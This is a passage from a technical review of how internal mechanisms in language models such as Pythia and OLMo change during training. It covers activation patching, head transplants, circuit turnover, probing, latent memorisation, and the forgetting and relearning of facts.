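The first causal test uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. Dahiya and Blondin ran a copy of the prompt with the second "John" changed to "Alice", and saved the vectors at that position in layers 3 to 5. They then ran the original prompt, overwrote its vectors at the second "John" with the saved ones, and let the later layers run normally.

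As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of the same length as the originals, both at the second "John" and at three other positions. The table shows how far each replacement moved the average margin in the 160-million-weight model.

| Position overwritten | Replacement | Change at the low point | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | from the other prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
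| Second mention of the repeated name | random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name | random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| The right name | random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first mention | random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The effect changes sign only at the second mention. At the low point, the model does better without the information stored there, but by the end of training it depends on that information. Random vectors work as well as those from the other prompt, so the change comes from destroying the original state rather than from inserting "Alice". Without that state, neither checkpoint has much of a preference, with an average margin of +0.20 at the low point and −0.33 at the end of training.

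This test locates the important information but doesn't identify it. It could be a signal that the name has already appeared. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the vectors that separates repeated names from new ones, and removed it at the low point. If this signal were causing the wrong preference, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 0.317 to 0.270 when they removed twice the direction and to 0.230 when they removed four times. The early model therefore already encodes that "John" is a repeat, and that information isn't what leads it to the wrong answer.

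### Heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the attention heads that caused the wrong preference. They replaced the output of each head in turn and selected those whose replacement raised both the probability of the right name and its margin over two other names. This left 21 of the 144 heads in the 160-million-weight model. They fixed this set before testing it on prompts with different names and templates.

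For the main test, they replaced each head's output with its average output over prompts in which no name repeats. They used an average because the output from a single other prompt, though simpler to use, could have introduced a competing name and improved the score for the wrong reason.

The replacement raised the margin by 0.804 in the 160-million-weight model, 0.285 in the 410-million one and 0.381 in the 1-billion one. The first increase is about as large as that model's whole preference for the wrong name. The other two are roughly 40% and 70% of the preference in their models, though the comparison is loose because the prompts were different. The selected heads therefore probably account for only part of the dip in the larger models.

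To test whether the selected heads copy "John" from the text or push towards it in some other way, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only what those heads read at the first "John" with the vectors from a prompt containing another name. In the 160-million-weight model, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The same pattern appeared in the other models. The heads' output changes with the name they read, which is good evidence that they copy it.

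Dahiya and Blondin also compared the selected heads with 200 other sets of heads from the same layers that had similar attention patterns and outputs. In EleutherAI's 160-million-weight model, the selected set raised the margin by 1.092, while the best control set raised it by only 0.056. In their rerun of that model, the figures were 0.319 and 0.316. The evidence that these particular heads matter is therefore strong for the original model and weak for the rerun.

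Another possible explanation is that the model gives a name a special boost when it appears twice. In that case, two mentions should raise the name's logit by more than the sum of what each mention adds alone. They raised it by less in every model, which fits ordinary copying better.

### The suppressing head and the weight transplant

To find out what ends the dip, Dahiya and Blondin took the finished model, replaced each head's output with its average, and chose the head whose replacement lowered the margin most. In the 160-million-weight model, this is head 9 in layer 8. It attends from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. They then followed the same head back through training.

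| Step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head is almost inactive at the low point and strongly active 1,000 steps later, when accuracy is recovering. The matching dates alone don't show that the head caused the recovery, since many other parts of the model changed in those 1,000 steps. Dahiya and Blondin therefore copied the head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point and left the rest of the early model alone. They measured the result as a share of the total improvement over training:

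share = (margin after transplant − margin at low point) / (final margin − margin at low point)

| Model | Low point | After transplant | End of training | Share of the improvement | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% | 0.687 |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% | 0.893 |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% | 0.810 |

Copying one head's weights is enough to turn the average preference from wrong to right at all three model sizes. Copying eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11% of the improvement. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the 160-million-weight model at −0.535, still a preference for the wrong name. The head therefore had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of the early one. In the 410-million-weight model, also copying the eight heads that most strongly promote the right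 name raised the share of the improvement recovered from 68% to 88%.

The random control is a weaker test than it sounds because it excluded the 20 heads that most directly favour the right name. It shows that an arbitrary set of mature heads doesn't help, but a head that promotes "Mary" might also have ended the dip. The transplant shows that the mature head can reverse the preference, but it doesn't show that the model needed this head to recover during training. Replacing the head's output in the finished 160-million-weight model cuts the margin by 2.66, yet accuracy stays at 0.78. In the two larger models, accuracy stays at 0.90 and 0.99. Resuming training from the low point with the head disabled would show whether the model recovers without it.

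Dahiya and Blondin followed the same set of name-copying heads through the rest of training in EleutherAI's 160-million-weight model and found that the set went from harming the right answer to helping it, rather than simply disappearing. Whether a head helps or harms depends on the rest of the network, so testing it at one checkpoint doesn't establish its role at another.

### How far the explanation extends

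The full account, in which copying comes first and suppression later, covers only the three main models. Other models show parts of the pattern. In the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, overwriting the state at the second mention raises the margin at its low point during training (by 0.837 and 0.434, respectively) and lowers it by about 4 at the end of training.

In two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs, a different head in each run later becomes the suppressing head. Replacing that head at step 1,500 changes the margin by about 0.002, while replacing it at the end of training lowers the margin by 1.93 in one run and 1.51 in the other. The effect at the second mention also changes sign in OLMo-1B, but the early effect is only +0.045, about a fifth of the preference it would have to explain.

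Results on other tasks are mixed. The same change of sign appears at all three main sizes in the task about the last two digits of a year, even though the 410-million-weight model was already above chance at the early checkpoint. The role of an internal state can therefore reverse without the model going through a period of wrong answers. On a test of facts with a competing entity, accuracy fell from 0.567 at step 512 to 0.083 at step 3,000, then rose to 0.917. The head that later suppresses the competing entity had almost no effect during the dip.

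Subject-verb agreement, the task in the cabinet sentence, didn't fit the pattern. Dahiya and Blondin found that overwriting the state at the distracting noun raised the score by 0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at the end of training. So the explanation for the name task doesn't necessarily apply to a model that switches from "are" to "is".

It also remains unclear why copying develops first. To see whether the training data could be responsible, Dahiya and Blondin trained very small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the sequences, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the first symbol came back in third place and the answer was the middle one:

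```
common:  x y z  ->  z
rare:    a b a  ->  b
```

All ten runs dipped below chance on the rare sequences before learning them, but this was easy to do because chance was only 1% or 2%. Better evidence comes from nine of the ten runs, in which disrupting the repeated symbol first helped and later hurt, as in the name task. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is therefore enough to produce the pattern.

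A second experiment mixed examples of the name task into ordinary text. At rates of 5% and 15%, accuracy on new names dipped to 0.457 and 0.467, then recovered to about 0.9. With 300 test prompts, these dips are only one to one and a half standard errors below chance, although they appeared with all three seeds. At 30% there was no dip, and without added examples the model never learned the task. How often the examples appear therefore affects whether accuracy dips, but neither experiment shows what in the Pile causes the dip in Pythia.

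### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Tigges and colleagues also studied the name task in Pythia, but found mostly stability. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that keep at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when everything else receives input from an altered prompt.

In the finished 160-million-weight model, the circuit for the name task works in three steps. First, induction heads, which respond to words that have appeared before, detect the repeated name. A second group of heads then passes this information to the end of the prompt. There, some heads copy the other name and others lower the logit of the repeated one.

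They then measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step at earlier and later checkpoints, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They didn't shift dramatically during training, but the individual heads did change. In the 160-million-weight model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, around training step 14,300. The model's performance didn't fall, because other heads took over.

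This is consistent with the early dip, because Tigges and colleagues started measuring only once every type of head was present in the circuit, and the dip comes while the circuit is still forming. They suggest that analysing one checkpoint may also help researchers understand earlier and later phases of training. For the name task, that seems true once the circuit has formed, but the finished circuit would not correctly explain the model's behaviour at step 2,000, when the main suppressing head was barely active.

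These results mean that, in a late reversal, the loss of a head is only weak evidence that the model has lost a behaviour. A researcher who noticed only that head 6 had stopped copying names might have wrongly expected the model to fail. To conclude that a behaviour has been lost, a researcher also needs to see performance fall, and must then explain why no other head made up for the loss.

Tigges and colleagues found one marked decline near the end of training, when Pythia-70M got worse at subject-verb agreement on prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". This is the closest real counterpart to the invented cabinet trajectory, but their score is an average difference in probability, so its fall doesn't show that individual answers reversed. They didn't trace the cause, and their analysis of the algorithm covered only the name task, which Pythia-70M never learns.

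### Heads that change roles in factual recall

Heads involved in recalling facts also change roles during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts, such as a country's capital or a film's director, at 40 points in training and at the end. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places by 104 billion tokens, and on people's names by 293 billion.

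For each prompt, researchers traced which attention heads contributed to each token. They then sorted the heads by whether they contributed to text in general, to the names of subjects and answers, to the answers for one type of fact, or only to the answers for individual facts. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and most of the new ones were specialised.

The heads for individual facts changed most. Hakimi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. For these heads, the overlap between the last snapshot and the finished model was only 0.2. The change may have been gradual, because the last snapshot comes at 838 billion tokens and the finished model had trained on about 2.7 trillion.

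Some of the turnover may also come from the method. A head counts as active if its contribution passes a fixed threshold, so a small change in a borderline head can switch its label. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, the study counted 402 switches in one direction between "active for individual facts" and "inactive", and 427 in the other. If many heads were fluctuating around the threshold, we would expect similar counts in both directions.

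Hakimi and colleagues report that feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, were more stable than attention heads. They didn't test whether disabling or replacing components changed the answers, so their results describe which heads contribute at each stage but don't show that a change in a head's role caused the model to gain or lose a fact.

### Signs that come before a behaviour

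If a behaviour depends on several parts, the first of them may appear before the behaviour does. The best-known example involves induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a text contains "Vernon Blake" and later "Vernon" again, an induction head at the second "Vernon" attends to "Blake" and raises its logit. This depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has recorded at "Blake" that the previous word was "Vernon".

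Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used public checkpoints to check the order in which previous-token heads and copying appear. Howe measured copying by how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. In Pythia, previous-token heads were clearly present after 1.07 billion tokens (step 512), with a score of 0.37 against a threshold of 0.10, but the copying advantage was only 0.02. It rose to 9.7 at the next checkpoint tested. OLMo and OLMo-2 each had a checkpoint with previous-token heads but little or no copying.

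All five Pythia models that Howe tested began copying at the same checkpoint, so they can't show whether copying begins earlier when its precursor forms earlier. To test this, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Previous-token heads formed a median of 975 steps before copying began, and the two times had a rank correlation of 0.977. The time at which the training loss crossed a threshold ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps before copying began.

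The signal can also be wrong. Howe designed another language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that couldn't learn induction. Previous-token heads formed in all ten. Requiring an early rise in copying at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms. A precursor is therefore a necessary part that happens to form early, and the rest may not follow. The study is a single-author preprint about one ability in small models. Most abilities have no known precursor.

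Howe also noticed that the score of the strongest induction head in Pythia-70M fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens (about step 32,000), less than a quarter of the way through training. The score measures where the head attends, so it doesn't by itself show how much worse the model became at copying. Howe doesn't propose a cause and didn't test whether the loss could be predicted from the model's internals.

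Pythia-70M also lost the pronoun rule and got worse at subject-verb agreement. A weakened set of heads could explain all of these changes, or the limited capacity of a small model could. None of the studies described here tested either explanation.

### The order in which parts of a circuit appear

A longer sequence of parts appears in Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompts contain four sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after sentences about food, and the model has to label a fifth. In some prompts each label appears twice, and in others every label appears only once. They tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 with 1 billion weights and five with 7 billion, and looked for three behaviours:

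| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that has repeated | by 21 billion tokens | by 42 billion tokens |
| Usually gives no label if none has repeated | between 315 and 839 billion | by 42 billion |
| Chooses the label that fits the sentence, with no repeats to help | never | by 630 billion |

The first date in each column is the earliest checkpoint tested. Gao and Gao conclude that copying comes first, withholding second and choosing by meaning last. However, the 7-billion-weight model already copied and withheld at its earliest checkpoint, so the evidence that copying comes before withholding is from the 1-billion-weight model alone. Only the 7-billion-weight model learned to choose by meaning, and its accuracy was 0.67 when that behaviour first appeared. Each result comes from just 30 prompts.

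As in the name task, the effect of some components changed sign. Gao and Gao disabled the heads that detect a repeated label and counted how often the model gave a label when none had repeated. Disabling these heads made such labels more frequent early in the 7-billion-weight model's training and less frequent at the end.

To study what makes a model learn to withhold an answer, Gao and Gao also trained transformers with 3.4 million weights on different versions of the labelling task. When copying the matching label was always correct, the models never learned to withhold an answer. When the right label was unpredictable in prompts without repeats, all four runs that learned the task developed an internal signal that controlled copying. These results suggest that suppression might come after copying in Pythia partly because restraining copying has no benefit until copying starts to produce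 errors. Testing this would require changing Pythia's training text.

### Whether any of this explains a late reversal

None of the five studies shows what causes a late reversal, and the work on reversals and shifts of control in earlier sections leaves a similar gap. In the pronoun case, the point where the margin crosses zero shows when the preference changed but not which heads were responsible. The shift of control in the made-up-word task mostly concerns an ability that models gain. Singh and colleagues came closest when they traced the fading of in-context learning to changes in first-layer heads, but their small model only labelled handwritten characters, so the result may not apply to language models.

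Researchers could apply the tests from the name task to a late reversal in the opposite direction. Pythia-70M would be a practical model to start with because it has only 48 heads and its pronoun accuracy falls a long way. A researcher could transplant each head's weights from a checkpoint before the fall into one after it. If only a few heads restored the right answers on both conflict and agreement items, the loss would probably lie in those heads. Transplanting heads the other way would show whether a new competing pattern is enough to break the rule.

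A failed transplant would be harder to interpret. The surrounding layers may have changed so much that the old head no longer receives the input it needs, even if losing that head did cause the reversal. Heads also exchange roles during training, so the researcher would have to search for the important ones at both checkpoints instead of following a single head. A successful transplant would identify what changed inside the model, but not why training changed it. Finding the reason requires resuming training on altered text.

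## What a trajectory can show about what a model has learned

The curve alone can't show whether a model that switches from "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" has forgotten how to match a verb to its subject. At least five different histories could produce the same curve, and they lead to different predictions about the model's answers to other prompts and the effects of small changes to its weights.

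### Five explanations for one curve

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that best separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The early right answers came from word frequency, and the model never learned the rule | While the conflict items are right, some agreement items are wrong, and accuracy is low on phrases absent from the training text | Conflict and agreement items at the same early checkpoints; unseen items |
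| The model learned the rule, and later training erased it | The subject no longer affects the verb in any wording, and relearning is as slow as for a model that never had the rule | Brief retraining, compared with a control |
| The model still has the rule, but a competing pattern outweighs it | The subject still affects the margin, and weakening the competing pattern brings the right answer back | Patching; reading the answer from internal states |
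| The model now reads the prompt differently | Right answers continue in other wordings or return after a few solved examples | Rewording; examples in the prompt |
| The change is noise | The margin stays near zero, and the switch doesn't last or doesn't recur | Neighbouring checkpoints, new items and other seeds |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. For instance, a rule might weaken while a competing rule grows stronger, leaving the two so evenly matched that small fluctuations decide individual answers.

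Some of the tests rule out fewer explanations than they seem to. A right answer on an unseen phrase rules out recall of that phrase, but not a general preference for "are", so the unseen items also need both singular and plural subjects. Muckatira and colleagues point out about their own test that a model may have seen the rule even if it hasn't seen the phrase.

Internal tests can also cast doubt on how researchers have labelled a loss. Li and Sreedhar describe the loss of the pronoun rule as displacement. In models that kept the rule, a single last-layer head supplied 75% to 90% of the margin between "she" and "he", and disabling it removed the margin. In models that lost the rule, no head had that role, and none of the gender directions they fitted moved the margin by more than 0.22. They call these tests exploratory, but the results fit erasure at least as well as displacement.

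### Ability and performance

A model's performance is what it does on a particular prompt, while its ability is what it can do over a stated range of prompts with a stated amount of help. A fixed test measures performance, and a single wording can make a model look less able than it is. For instance, adding one solved example to the prompt raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on two of the inverse-scaling tasks.

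Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, made a similar distinction for models that learn one task after another. They argue that a drop in performance on an old task often reflects a loss of "task alignment", roughly the model's readiness to apply what it has learned to that task, rather than a loss of knowledge. The first few updates on a new task can disrupt this alignment. Keeping the model's bottom layers fixed substantially improved performance in four settings.

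Help can also produce the right answer in a model that has lost the ability. If every solved example in the prompt ends in "are", a model that copies the last verb will answer "are" too. The examples therefore need a mixture of "is" and "are", and some should be conflict items. Retraining is riskier, because enough of it will teach the rule to a model that never had it. To show that an ability survived, a researcher has to give the same help to a model that never learned the rule and find that this model benefits less.

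### Whether a readable answer is a known answer

Researchers often look for surviving knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's hidden states. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily accessible form, but not that the model uses it.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes classified sentences as morally loaded ("She betrayed the woman") or neutral ("She greeted the woman"). Their average accuracy reached 0.94 by step 4,000 and barely changed after that.

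The probe's success by step 4,000 is not enough to show that the model could tell right from wrong, because most of that success could come from vocabulary. A classifier that used only which words appeared, with no language model involved, scored 0.86 on the same kind of pairs.

In a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson used sentence pairs whose moral difference depends on how words combine, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The probe was trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of its contrasting words with the other three. It scored 0.848 on the finished model, against 0.598 for the word-based classifier. This is good evidence that the hidden states combine information from several words, but it still doesn't show that the model uses this combined information in its behaviour.

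The study also measured fragility by adding random noise to the hidden states until the probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. An encoding is more fragile if it takes less noise to cause this drop.

| Measure, averaged over layers | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Noise needed to defeat the probe | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| The same, relative to the size of the hidden states | 13.8 | 15.0 |

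In the second row, the encoding appears to become almost four times as fragile while accuracy stays level. In the third row, nearly all of that change disappears. The numbers in the hidden states had mostly become smaller, so a fixed amount of noise disturbed them more. Reblitz-Richardson reports this problem but recommends the unscaled measure for comparisons within a layer. That measure seems unsafe for a trajectory, because the size of a layer's hidden states can change between checkpoints.

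Three fine-tuned versions of one early checkpoint differed in fragility, although their probe accuracies were almost identical, between 0.74 and 0.75. The version trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" was the most fragile, with a scaled noise level of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The effect is small, and the 95% interval for the difference from the version trained on stories runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

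A model can answer wrongly even when a probe can read the relevant information from its hidden states. At the low point of the name task, the hidden states already marked the repeated name as a repeat, yet the model still gave it a higher probability than the correct name. A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss information held in a more complex form. To make a stronger case that a model has learned something, a researcher would first show that a probe beats a word-based classifier on new kinds of sentence, then change the information in the hidden state and check that the model's answer changes accordingly.

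### Text that returns after random changes to the weights

Some text that a model can no longer produce can still be recovered from its weights. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed passages through training in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They chose passages that were hard to compress and that, by their count, appeared only once in the training text. They gave the model 32 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the real continuation.

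A passage's score rose and fell between checkpoints, but the model's output did not drift steadily away from the original text. After failing to reproduce some passages, a model could later reproduce them again without further training on them.

To test whether these passages had been stored all along, Duan and colleagues selected ones that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 of Pythia-1B but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and kept the best continuation. The noisy copies reproduced the passages about as well as the step-19,000 model did.

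The controls make luck an unlikely explanation. The same procedure didn't recover passages the model had seen but never memorised, or passages it had not yet seen. Drawing 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness didn't recover the hidden passages. The hidden passages also had a much lower loss than the others, so the model already gave them a fairly high probability.

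Duan and colleagues picked passages that they knew would return, so the result doesn't show what share of all lost text is recoverable. It is also doubtful that all of these passages appeared only once in the training data. One example in the paper is an automated message from an Ubuntu help channel, and such messages tend to recur in chat logs with small changes. Duan and colleagues repeated an analysis without passages that shared a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but that filter would miss variants with shorter matching runs.

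The method doesn't transfer directly to grammatical rules. If a model is nearly undecided between "are" and "is", about half of 200 noisy copies will choose "are" by chance, so the best copy will almost certainly be right. A fair version would compare the average margin over all the copies with the same average for a model that never learned the rule.

### Facts that fade when the model stops seeing them

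The best evidence for forgetting during pretraining comes from an experiment with invented facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with the optimizer's state restored. They inserted short passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the normal training text. A passage appeared once, ten times word for word, or in ten paraphrases, with 100 steps between repetitions. Ordinary training then continued.

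They tracked the log-probability of the missing words in 1,800 test sentences. Some of these came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine facts from several sentences. Each exposure raised the log-probability within a few steps, and it began to fall again soon afterwards. The share of the gain that remained *t* steps after the last peak is

R(t) = (log p at t − log p before the first exposure) / (log p at the peak − log p before the first exposure)

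R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of *t*. The slopes below are for the 7-billion-weight model, starting from 500 billion tokens.

| Test sentence | Same text ten times | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combining several facts | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A slope of 0.25 means that a quarter of the original gain disappears with every tenfold increase in steps. This assumes base-10 logarithms, because with natural logarithms the gain would vanish within about 55 steps, and part of it remained at step 2,000. If a fact doesn't reappear in the training data for long enough, the model therefore loses nearly all of the gain, which may be why models are poor at rare facts.

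The model was slower to forget word-for-word repetitions at the latest of three checkpoints. The difference disappeared when Chang, Park and colleagues gave all three the same learning rate, so it came from smaller updates rather than firmer learning.

Average measures can hide this kind of loss. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on part of the Pile and then on another general collection of text. The model's overall predictions for the Pile text kept improving after the switch. But its recall fell sharply, and recovered slowly, for people, places and other named things that were common in the first collection and rarer in the second.

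Both experiments measured only the model's output, so neither shows that the facts were erased. Chang, Park and colleagues didn't check whether the model would relearn the faded facts faster than new ones. Many of those facts may never have been the model's first choice, in which case their fading didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their results are compatible with those of Duan and colleagues, who selected passages that came back. Most of what a model gains from a single passage can fade even if some passages remain recoverable.

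### Faster relearning

Relearning a forgotten list of words usually takes less time than learning it for the first time. Psychologists have used this advantage, called savings, to measure memory since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in 1885. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) applied this measure to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a finished language model, using 576 invented facts.

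Zhou gave each fact three possible histories. For the fact that the element of someone called Myrorak is zoridium, they were:

| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code, and somebody else's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

The control makes the names and answers equally familiar without connecting them. Zhou rotated the facts across several runs so that each one appeared in each history. All the models then trained on about 3,000 other facts, and after 100 steps Zhou taught them the original fact again.

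Of the 192 facts reserved for the final test, the model relearned those with the "learned" history faster. Over the first 16 updates, their log-odds rose by an average of 0.177 more than in the control, and this advantage was clear with all three seeds. Facts with the "wrong" history had no advantage over the control (−0.002), so practice at answering that type of question doesn't explain the result. The effect is small in practice. The model needed about four updates to reach a probability of 0.9 on a new fact, and earlier learning reduced that by about 0.7 of an update, or 18%.

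When relearning began, the model had only partly forgotten the facts it had learned earlier, so those facts had a small head start. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this, but the adjustment relies on some extrapolation. A fact with no trace left in the model's answers might not show the same savings.

Sometimes no reteaching is needed. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from different halves of a list. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of set A collapsed, partly returned without any further training on A, and then slowly declined. For each fact in A, they split the change in its logits into two parts:

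logits now − logits at the start = change shared by similar facts + change specific to this fact

Subtracting the shared part removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse was therefore a general shift towards the new answers, and the decline came from damage to individual facts. The shift hid the old facts, and it partly reversed as the model learned the new ones.

They found a similar collapse in OLMo-2 1B when they fine-tuned it on new facts. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update brought back most of the lost answers, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, the old answers never returned on their own, yet this edit still recovered most of them. So even answers that stay lost to the end of training may not have been erased. These results come from only one pretrained model,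 and from fine-tuning, where the new text differs sharply from the old.

Two other studies look for similar traces. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) finds that replaying some of the original training samples to GPT-2 Small reactivates parts of the circuits for forgotten facts. Replay also teaches the facts again, so without a control like Zhou's, the study can't distinguish recovery from new learning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests for savings in speech models that have forgotten their first language, and swaps layers between models to locate the advantage.

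Nobody has yet run a controlled relearning test on a late reversal in pretraining. A suitable control is hard to find. A checkpoint from before the model learned the rule is unsuitable because it is worse at everything. For a small model, a researcher could train a second model on text without evidence for the rule, then retrain both and compare how quickly each learns the rule.

### One invented trajectory, from observation to claim

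In the invented cabinet run, the margin of "are" over "is" was +1.3 at step 20,000 and −0.6 at the end. The four versions of the sentence used earlier can show what lies behind that change. Let M be the logit of "are" minus that of "is" for any version. Then, approximately,

M = g + s × S + n × N

S is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and N is the same for the nearest noun. The value of *s* measures how much the subject affects M, and is half the difference between the average M for plural subjects and for singular ones. The value of *n* is calculated the same way for the nearest noun. The average of all four values of M is *g*, which measures any general preference for "are".

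The table shows three possible models at the end of training. Positive values of M favour "are".

| | Step 20,000 | End: nearest noun outweighs subject | End: subject no longer matters | End: general shift to "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| The key to the cabinets | −1.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −3.6 |
| The keys to the cabinets | +2.3 | +3.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
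| The key to the cabinet | −2.7 | −4.2 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Subject effect, *s* | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Nearest-noun effect, *n* | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General preference, *g* | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2.1 |

All three give the same result on the original prompt. The first two also have identical margins on both conflict items and answer both agreement items correctly, so their accuracy is the same. They differ in the size of their margins on the agreement items, which are large only if the subject and the nearest noun both still affect the answer.

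Suppose the measurements match the first of the three. The claim can then grow as the evidence does:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One prompt at every checkpoint | This model first prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and later prefers "is" |
| 200 similar prompts that meet the criteria for a late reversal | The preference changed for this type of sentence, and noise is an unlikely explanation |
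| At step 20,000, right answers for singular and plural subjects, including in unseen phrases | The model was using the subject's number, not just a common verb or a memorised phrase |
| *s* falls from 2.0 to 1.8, while *n* rises from 0.5 to 2.2 | The subject still matters, but the nearest noun now matters more |
| The same pattern in three other wordings | The change isn't a response to one way of phrasing the test |
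| Overwriting the model's state at "cabinet" brings back "are" | Information at the nearest noun helps cause the wrong answer |
| The same reversal in all ten runs with different seeds | The reversal is typical of models of this size trained on this text |

A defensible claim would be that in models of this size trained on this text, late in training, the nearest noun comes to influence the verb more than the subject does, although the subject still has some influence. This is narrower than "the model forgot agreement", and it leaves open what in the training text caused the change.

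If *s* had fallen to 0.1, we could claim only that the subject no longer affects the verb on these prompts. To say the rule had been erased, we would also need to show that rewording the prompts, adding examples and briefly retraining the model all failed to bring it back.

### Inferences that fail

A finished model that gives a wrong answer may have learned the rule earlier in training and then lost it, as the smaller Pythia models did with the pronoun rule.

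A right answer at a single checkpoint is equally weak evidence of a lasting ability, given how quickly OLMo-3-32B's arithmetic scores collapsed and recovered. Sparse checkpoints can also misrepresent when a loss was deepest and how severe it was. In Zhou's first, coarse set of checkpoints, forgetting appeared deepest at step 250, where the log-odds gap between learned and control facts was 1.1 to 1.5. More closely spaced checkpoints showed that the gap had already shrunk to about 0.4 around step 100 and then partly recovered.

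Results from one model family may not hold for another, and even the same architecture can behave differently on different text. Li and Sreedhar's small transformer, for example, kept the pronoun rule on children's stories but not on web pages. Palit and colleagues found that whether old facts returned in OLMo-2 1B during fine-tuning depended on which new facts they used. A finding therefore applies first to the model, text and training settings it came from.

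A base model's trajectory isn't enough to predict how the version released to users will behave. Developers usually train a base model further on instructions and preferred answers, which can improve or worsen its performance. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B on documents that state facts, its recall of old facts first rose slightly, because it became more likely to continue a prompt with an answer, and then collapsed as training went on. The released version may give an answer that the base model lost late in pretraining, or fail to give one that it kept, so researchers have to run the same test on the released version too.
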